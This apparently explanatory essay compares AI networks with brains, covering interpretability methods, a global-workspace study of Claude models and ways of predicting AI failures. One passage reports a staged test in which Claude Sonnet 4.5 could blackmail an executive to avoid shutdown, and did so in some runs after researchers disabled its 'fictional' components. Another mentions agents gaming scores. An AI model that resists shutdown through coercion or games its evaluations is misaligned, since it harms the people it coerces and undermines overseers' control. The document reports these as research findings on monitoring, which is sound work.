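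The researchers calculated how differently people's brains responded to each pair of the eight patterns, which gave 28 numbers. They did the same for every attention head and scored how closely the results matched the human data. They also measured each head's effect on the answer by copying its activity from an intact example into one with a scrambled pattern and checking how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Another score measured how well a head represented the abstract pattern, regardless of the words or symbols used. Finally, they switched off more and more heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of heads at random.

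| How the researchers ranked the heads | Largest extra loss of accuracy, average of 17 models | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Likeness to human brain activity | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they did contribute something. But a head's likeness to the brain hardly predicted its effect on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017.

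A part of a system can carry information that the rest barely uses. A car's speedometer tracks its speed closely, but disconnecting it does not slow the car down. This can also happen in a language model, because each attention head must distribute its attention among the available tokens even if later layers make little use of the result. Some heads attended mainly to the odd item in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is also where people tended to look. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

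The human recordings may also reflect where people looked and what they attended to as much as how they reasoned. An attention head and a brain can both respond to an unusual item and then do different things with it. A high alignment score may therefore show that they take in the sequence in similar ways, but not that they solve the problem in the same way.

This experiment used only one task and one average brain signal, and other heads may have compensated when the researchers removed the brain-like ones. Studies using other methods have found a closer link between alignment and performance. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), by Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva, describes language models trained to match brain activity less well. Pinier and colleagues report that these models did worse on later language tasks. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found that units selected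 for responding to language were important to a model's performance and more brain-like than random units.

### The case for convergence

Different networks may still learn similar representations because they learn about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" both come from the same kind of event, so a system that learns enough from either photographs or sentences should represent dogs in a similar way. Huh and colleagues compared which items vision and language models represented as similar, and found that more capable language models agreed better with vision models. Agreement was still only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they said they did not know whether to count this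 as strong or weak.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for what vision models have in common. They gave 162 models 22,248 images of objects and used 50 dimensions to summarise how each model grouped the images. One dimension might be high for animals and another for red things. The researchers then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. People could usually make sense of the most widely shared dimensions, which mostly captured kinds of object, but they could find no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared ones.

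Models with more of the shared dimensions were also better at predicting both macaque IT activity and people's choices in the odd-one-out task, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76. This is good evidence that some likeness between networks and brains is more than a quirk of one model or measure. It also fits Muzellec and Kar's finding that the units networks share with the brain are the most useful for predicting behaviour.

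The convergence is only partial. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, about 64% of the score from repeated analyses of the same model. Dimensions specific to one model affected how it grouped the images as much as shared ones did. The shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Larger and more accurate models did not have more shared dimensions, which does not fit well with the idea that scale drives convergence. Mahner and colleagues also describe evidence that some measures overstate the similarity of larger networks.

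It is also unclear what the models are converging on. Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence to the structure of the world, but the models Mahner and colleagues studied mostly learned from photographs that people chose to take, and engineers built them for tasks that people find useful. Some of the agreement may come from these human interests. Testing networks on images that matter little to people would help separate the two explanations.

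Networks can also resemble brains in how their representations change with learning. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes how scientists trained animals and a network to identify the same objects. As the network improved, its activity reorganised in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the animals' brains. But similar changes need not come from the same learning method. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared the error signals that backpropagation produces in a network with human brain activity, and found that their order and location in the brain did not fit a biologically plausible version of the algorithm.

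## Reading AI systems with the methods of neuroscience

Matching a network's activity to brain recordings can show what the two have in common, but it doesn't explain how either works. Neuroscientists have long investigated what a part of the brain does by recording from it, damaging it, decoding its signals or stimulating it. Researchers now do much the same to artificial networks, and they can misread the results in the same ways.

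### Four methods and their counterparts

| In a brain | In a network | What goes in | What comes out | The mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording single cells | Unit inspection | Many varied inputs | The inputs that most activate a cell or unit | Taking what a unit responds to as its job |
| Lesions | Ablation | A task, with one part switched off | The change in performance | Taking the failed task as the part's job |
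| Decoding | Probes | Activity, labelled with what was present | A formula that predicts the label | Assuming the system uses the information |
| Stimulation | Steering | A task, with extra activity added | A change in behaviour | Assuming the system normally produces the behaviour this way |

To inspect a unit in a language model, a researcher runs thousands of texts through the model and lists those that activate the unit most. Even if the top ten all mention bridges, the unit may also respond, less strongly, to many other things, so calling it a bridge unit could be wrong.

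Ablation, or disabling part of a network, shows whether the network needs that part, which inspection cannot show. Ablation revealed that an attention head's likeness to the brain indicates little about its importance to a model's performance. But a part can be necessary without being specific to the task. Unplugging a radio stops the music, although the power cable would be needed for any other sound too. If disabling a part has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because a second part may do the same job.

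Researchers train a probe separately from the network to predict something, such as whether a text is in Spanish, from the network's activity. The probe is usually a weighted sum, like the one inside an artificial unit. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, had information about the slant of the folded surfaces but did not use it.

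Steering changes the activity directly:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity, v is a direction that stands for a concept, and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by taking the average activity on texts about the concept and subtracting the average on other texts. If those averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). A large α can push the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The added activity may also work indirectly, as when stimulating a nerve in the arm moves the hand, even though the nerve does not determine when the hand should move.

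### The microprocessor test

Conclusions about a brain are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

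In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Interfering with any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference.

No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might interpret results like these as evidence of "Donkey Kong cells." Each transistor does a small part of a general job, such as adding or storing numbers, and the three games happen to need different jobs done before the first frame appears. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed in this test could easily matter to a fourth game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it gave little idea of what they did.

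Recording the activity of transistors was misleading too. Some switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. The link probably arose because both the chip's activity and the screen's brightness change between stages of a game. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions did somewhat better. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

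Researchers can record every number in an artificial network, repeat a run exactly and undo any damage, none of which they can do with a brain. But these advantages are not enough to explain how a network works. Jonas and Kording had them too, because their simulated chip always behaved the same way and they could record every transistor, yet their analysis did not adequately explain how the chip processed information.

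Jonas and Kording lacked control over the task. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they suggest that lesions would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which code was running. They add that anyone who knew that chips contain adders could have looked for one. Researchers studying language models can both control the task and look for a specific calculation. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity between questions about months and questions about plain sums, they used closely matched questions and had a specific guess about what the model was calculating.

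### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Single units are hard to interpret partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known tool for separating these concepts has its origins in a theory of the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from the idea that any natural image can be described by a few patterns from a large set. They wrote a program that rebuilds small pieces of photographs as weighted sums of patterns. It learns the patterns by minimising a cost, which is, leaving out a scaling constant:

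E = Σ(image − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

Each φᵢ is a pattern, and each aᵢ is how strongly the program uses it. The first term is the squared error summed over all pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S might be the absolute value of aᵢ and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program therefore has to rebuild the image accurately while using few patterns.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel pieces of ten nature photographs. Most of the patterns came to resemble the small, angled receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, although nobody had built edges into the program. An older method without the sparsity penalty produced patterns that spread across the whole piece. The results show that sparse coding is enough to produce such receptive fields, but the brain might develop them in another way. The program did not account for complex cells.

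A sparse autoencoder does the same with a language model's internal activity in place of photographs. It is a separate network that turns the activity, x, into a list of features, f(x), most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual objective, where x̂ is the rebuilt activity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(f(x))

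The list usually has room for more concepts than there are units in the activity it describes. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) had explored this arrangement for vision.

For example, suppose a model has two units. "Violin" activates only the first, giving (1, 0), while "bridge" activates both, giving (0.6, 0.8). The two concepts share the first unit, so inspecting that unit alone could not separate them reliably. An autoencoder could have one feature for each unit or one for each concept. Either would rebuild the activity perfectly, so only the penalty differs. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the features, the costs are:

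| Text mentions | Activity | One feature per unit | One feature per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Training lowers the cost, so it favours the features that match the concepts.

The same penalty can also produce features that do not match the model's concepts. Suppose two concepts have a unit each but nearly always occur together, giving (1, 1). The penalty would be 0.20 for two separate features but only 0.14 for a single feature pointing in the combined direction, which would need a strength of about 1.41, so the autoencoder would tend to merge the two concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes two other common faults. A feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the model uses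 the general idea. A general feature may also unexpectedly stop responding wherever a more specific one takes over.

### How far to trust the features

If features were the model's own concepts, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained from different random starting weights, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The most important features may be the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in five models, 47–63% of all features recurred across training runs, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important did. These models' activity varies mostly along a few directions, and each run splits the largest of these directions into different features.

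Autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activity well even when many of their features don't recur. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they accounted for 99.6% of the variation in activity, but 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur.

Plausible descriptions of the features are weak evidence as well. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applied autoencoders to a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the resulting features still scored well on this test. Researchers knew in advance that this model had no learned concepts to find, so this is the kind of check Jonas and Kording recommended.

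Repeated training did distinguish the two networks. Autoencoders trained on the real GPT-2 shared a large set of stable features, while few features recurred for the random one. Recurrence is therefore a useful test of a feature, though the model may still not use a stable feature. For some tasks, an autoencoder may not be worth using. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which probes built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, including when data were scarce or some labels were wrong.

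### A global workspace in language models

Neuroscience can also suggest what to look for in AI systems. A reader's brain controls her breathing and turns lines into words without her noticing, but she can describe and reason with some of her thoughts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a search for something similar in Claude models. Global workspace theory explains the contrast by proposing that the brain has many specialised processes that work mostly on their own. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of these processes and makes it available for speech, planning and reasoning.

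Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with the link to speech. They looked for directions of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates for each layer:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the activity in that layer, h_final is the activity after the last layer at the same token or a later one, and the fraction measures how a small change in h alters h_final. The average covers a thousand texts, so it captures general tendencies rather than a connection specific to one sentence. Multiplying J by the current activity, and then by the model's output weights, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

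When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider component for the ant component and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

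A workspace should make the same information available for different purposes. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider set of 192 tests, such swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They failed most often when the original component was weak, as it usually was for numbers.

The theory also predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish component for the French one. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A probe would have found "Spanish" during all these tasks, but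 only some depended on that component.

Switching off the ten strongest components at each token had similarly uneven effects. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics dropped less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

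### How close the likeness is

The components behave like a workspace only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through until shortly before the end. Their capacity is limited. About 25 are active at once, many of them related, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present in the components at any one time.

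The network also seems organised to broadcast these components. In the middle layers, its artificial units amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads carry them between tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activity and asked whether it detected one, the model named the right concept in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they switched off the 1% of heads most specialised for carrying the components, but did not fall when they switched off random heads.

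*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call swapping one thought for another an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also point out that the brain's workspace keeps information active through feedback loops, whereas a language model passes it forward through its layers once for each token.

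Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, think the evidence for a privileged set of representations is strong but are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects directions that influence what the model produces, so it could gather representations that have little else in common. That would help explain their broad effects, but it would not easily explain why swapping Spanish for French changes some answers while the model keeps writing in Spanish. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also in the collection, replicated some of the findings on another model, so the evidence does not rest only on Anthropic's tests of its own systems.

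The lens can also reveal what the model's answers leave out. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model replied. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers switched off the components for such words, it did so in 13. But Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the lens alone to catch bad behaviour, because a well-practised routine might bypass these components and some plans can't be named in a single token.

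### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, action and report. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to feel pain. Gurnee and colleagues offer evidence about access and take no position on experience. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds numbers suggests that even this access is partial.

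Researchers dispute whether access implies experience, and these experiments do not settle the question. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of experience to disappear once scientists understand conscious information processing in enough detail. Butlin and colleagues treat access and experience as separate concepts. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside language models, but remain very uncertain whether the models experience anything.

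In one ablation, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the strongest components while Claude described its own stream of consciousness. Claude still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The components evidently help Claude write about experience, whether the subject is itself or someone else, and it could need them for that without having any experience of its own.

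## Predicting what an AI system will do

A person can often predict what a friend will do without knowing anything about the friend's brain. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* argues that people can do this because they share human experience. AI systems don't share it, and the essay concludes that they lack the qualities that would make them worthy of trust. Even without shared experience, though, people can predict where a system is likely to fail by learning how engineers trained it or by measuring its abilities carefully.

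### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when we expect a dropped cup to fall. From the design stance, we assume that a thing works as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want, then expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. If Ana believes that the last train leaves at ten and wants to get home, she will probably leave the party before ten.

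In 1971, Dennett used a chess computer as an example. Nobody could follow all its physical states during a game, and few opponents know its program. But a player who knows the rules and assumes that the computer wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thinks this stance is worth using because it predicts well, so the player doesn't first have to settle what is going on inside the machine.

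The prediction will be wrong if we assume the wrong aim. We will expect different behaviour from a software agent if we think it is trying to score well rather than do the task well, and the assumption that it is trying to score well better fits the agents that METR found preoccupied with scoring. The stance also assumes that the agent is competent. Anyone who assumed the small Llama model knew the order of the months would mispredict most of its answers about dates past December.

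### Abilities that come in bundles

People usually judge someone's competence by assuming that certain abilities go together. A manager who sees a new accountant complete a difficult tax return will assume that the accountant can add up a column of figures. Psychologists have good evidence for such assumptions about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers sorted human abilities into broad groups, each containing many narrower ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses one such scheme to profile GPT-4 and GPT-5.

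In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) describes what happens when people expect an AI system's intelligence to work like a human's, an expectation he calls cognitive anthropomorphism. For example, many image classifiers of the time had learned more than 100 breeds of dog but had no category for "dog", so a classifier shown an unfamiliar dog might answer "Chesapeake Bay retriever". A person who named that breed would probably know a lot about dogs, but the classifier had no more general answer to give.

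A hypothetical example shows how much time the assumption can waste. Suppose that 90% of people who can summarise a lease correctly can also work out when its notice period ends, but a model that summarises leases equally well gets the date right only 60% of the time. A property manager who has seen the model's summaries gives it 100 dates to work out, expecting 10 errors, and gets 40. If each correct date saves her 10 minutes and each wrong one wastes 30, she loses 600 minutes overall instead of saving the 600 she expected.

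Mueller suggests changing the AI, the user or the way they interact. Making the AI more human-like can help, but copying human weaknesses such as forgetting would defeat the purpose of using a machine. Users can learn from examples of a system's failures as well as its successes, and the system can show which features of an image led to its answer. He also warns that the mismatch can lead people to reject useful technology. For example, a property manager who gave up on the model after the 40 wrong dates would also lose its good summaries.

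### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people use one answer to predict another, which it calls the human generalization function. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey, which did not name the model, collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

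For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates, and used more of those. BERT predicted fairly well which new pairs would do so, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

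Vafa and colleagues then compared the expectations that BERT predicted with the real answers of eight models. They scored each answer with:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's confidence in it from 0 to 1, and α sets how much mistakes matter. α is 1 for someone willing to use a model when she is at least 50% confident in it, and 99 for someone who needs to be 99% confident. The researchers rescaled the average so that a perfect match scores 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca scored 0.392.

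The researchers conclude that large models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for a difference between models is weak. With α at 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people's predicted confidence on those questions averaged about 62%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. That gap is small for a sample of 500 pairs of questions. It is more worrying that, for each of the eight models, people would have put the chance of success at about 60% on the questions it got wrong.

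Some of the failures would surprise anyone who judged the model as they would a person. Llama 2 70B answered an economics question that required a calculation, which made people more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which positions some footballers had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem.

A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three. With ten questions of each kind, the first model would get all of the 10 questions it was given right, and the second would get 20 out of 30.

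### Failures on easy tasks

Stronger language models can be harder to predict. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) use an example from arithmetic to explain why in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people began to rely on them, but then found that a model might fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

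"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and estimated how difficult people would expect each question to be. The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, so human judgement was somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models were rarely reliable even on very easy questions. No Llama model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The newer models also declined to answer less often and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, many of which people overlooked.

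These models are now old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by somewhat newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these as anecdotal.

In 2026, AI models still had trouble with some tasks that people find easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model on one test read clocks with hands correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models also did very badly at first on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that people can solve without instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup. Predictions based only on the earlier scores would now badly underestimate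 the best systems.

A model can also be inconsistent on a single task. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study, ran twelve models three times each on a medical education task. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another, so a user who tried one of them only once could easily have misjudged it.

AI systems sometimes make errors where a person would expect them. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found almost perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the few mistakes were mostly on questions that involved probability or unsettled science. Different models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

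None of these studies repeats the 2024 test on current models, so it is unclear whether failures on easy questions have become rarer overall. Even if they have, the remaining failures may be harder to predict, because the soup and stove scenarios suggest that reasoning models make mistakes that are less like people's.

### The jagged frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this unevenness its best-known name in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). The frontier divides the tasks AI can do well from those it can't. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The paper tested the frontier's effects on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4.

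Across 18 tasks within the frontier, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. In a task outside the frontier, consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes with details that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

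The researchers designed the last task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people cross the frontier without noticing, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Newer models have also moved the frontier a long way since 2023.

Later experiments have mostly measured how much AI helps, and one also recorded what people expected. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on about half of them. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed programmers up. The trial was small, but it suggests that even experts who use a system daily may not learn from experience where it helps.

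### Predicting from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) proposes predicting a system's behavior from the problem it developed to solve. Biologists use the same approach with animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them again, does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, which depends less on stored food. Because language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, the paper predicts that they will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

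"Embers of Autoregression" reports a test of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" A person who can decode one such message can probably decode any other, because the method is the same for every shift and every sentence. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

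The wrong answer is fluent English, which fits the researchers' explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given the input is proportional to:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is how well the output accounts for the coded message, and the second is how common that output is in general. If a model understood the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit the message, and the second term would make no difference. But suppose its understanding is imperfect, and the correct but unusual sentence fits only nine times as well as a familiar wrong one. If the familiar sentence is 20 times as common, the product of the two terms is higher for the wrong sentence, by 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should follow this pattern, not that the model calculates the two terms separately.

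| Model and task | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a cipher into a likely or unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words to give a likely or unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, translating into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| o1-preview, decoding a cipher into a likely or unlikely sentence | 92% | 47% |

The last row comes from *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. Training for reasoning had raised accuracy, but unlikely answers were still harder for the model to produce. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, though it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1-preview could sort ordinary lists of words in either direction, but when every word began with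 the letter "i", it did much better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

The model also tended to write more reasoning before it gave an unlikely answer. Its accuracy at forming acronyms was almost the same whether it used the first letter of each word, which is common, or the second, which is rare. But it wrote far more when it used the second, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

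This approach can warn a user about a task that nobody has tested. Someone asking a model to convert temperatures to an invented scale can expect more trouble than with Fahrenheit, even though the arithmetic is no harder. She can ask the model to write a program for the conversion, since a program applies the same rule however unusual the numbers are. But the approach predicts only that one task will be harder than another, not how often the model will fail at either. Its predictions may also become less useful as developers add other kinds of training, each with its own effects.

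### Ability profiles

Estimating how often a model will fail requires testing it. An average score is not enough to predict whether it will get a particular question right, because a model that solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems may be almost certain to solve some of them and almost certain to fail others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict success on individual questions, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

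One method describes both questions and models on the same 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as social science, and other sources of difficulty. A language model follows written instructions with examples to rate how much a question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

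A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing abilities with demands therefore gives a reason for the prediction as well.

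One of the scales measures how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have seen a common question in training. Another measures how much work the question contains, which matters because each step adds a chance of error. If a model gets each simple sum right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured the programs' accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on the kinds of question used to train them, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely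 new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, but it did worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 that the 2025 paper gives for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of question, so it doesn't mean that 88% of predictions on new tasks were right.

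The profiles may also help settle arguments about whether AI can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. It is then more useful to ask at what level of demand a model starts to fail than whether it can reason.

Predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for the reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. This is a concern because many of the most capable systems are now reasoning models. The researchers think the cause is a shortage of very hard questions and of questions with unusual combinations of demands, both of which they could add. The tests also included few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt, so the results provide little evidence about software agents. Someone also has to profile each new model before the method can predict anything about it.

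Even an imperfect prediction can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the property manager's model still gets 60 of 100 dates right, but a profile now divides the leases into 50 that look easy for it and 50 that look hard. The model gets 45 of the first group right and 15 of the second. This split has an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the profiles achieved on new tasks. Each success saves 10 minutes and each failure loses 30, so delegation saves time overall only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. If she delegates only the first group, she saves 450 minutes and loses 150, for a net gain of 300 minutes, compared with a net loss of 600 when she delegated all 100. She has to work out the other 50 dates herself, including the 15 that the model would have got right.

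## Explaining why an AI system did what it did

An ability profile can show the property manager which dates her model will probably get wrong, but not why the model chose a particular date for a particular lease. If she asks the model, its answer will be fluent and may cite a clause. That clause may have played no part in producing the date, even if it is a good reason for it.

### Causes and reasons

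Suppose a chess player moves her knight out of habit. When a friend asks why, she looks at the board and points out that the knight now defends her queen. Defending the queen is a good reason for the move, but habit caused it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On his view, the reason explains the action only if it was also a cause.

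The friend can judge the reason by looking at the board, but to judge the cause he would have to know whether she would have moved the knight even if the queen had been safe. Hahn and Tešić's *Argument and Explanation* treats the two as closely related but distinct. An argument that a move is good is easy to mistake for an explanation of why the player made it.

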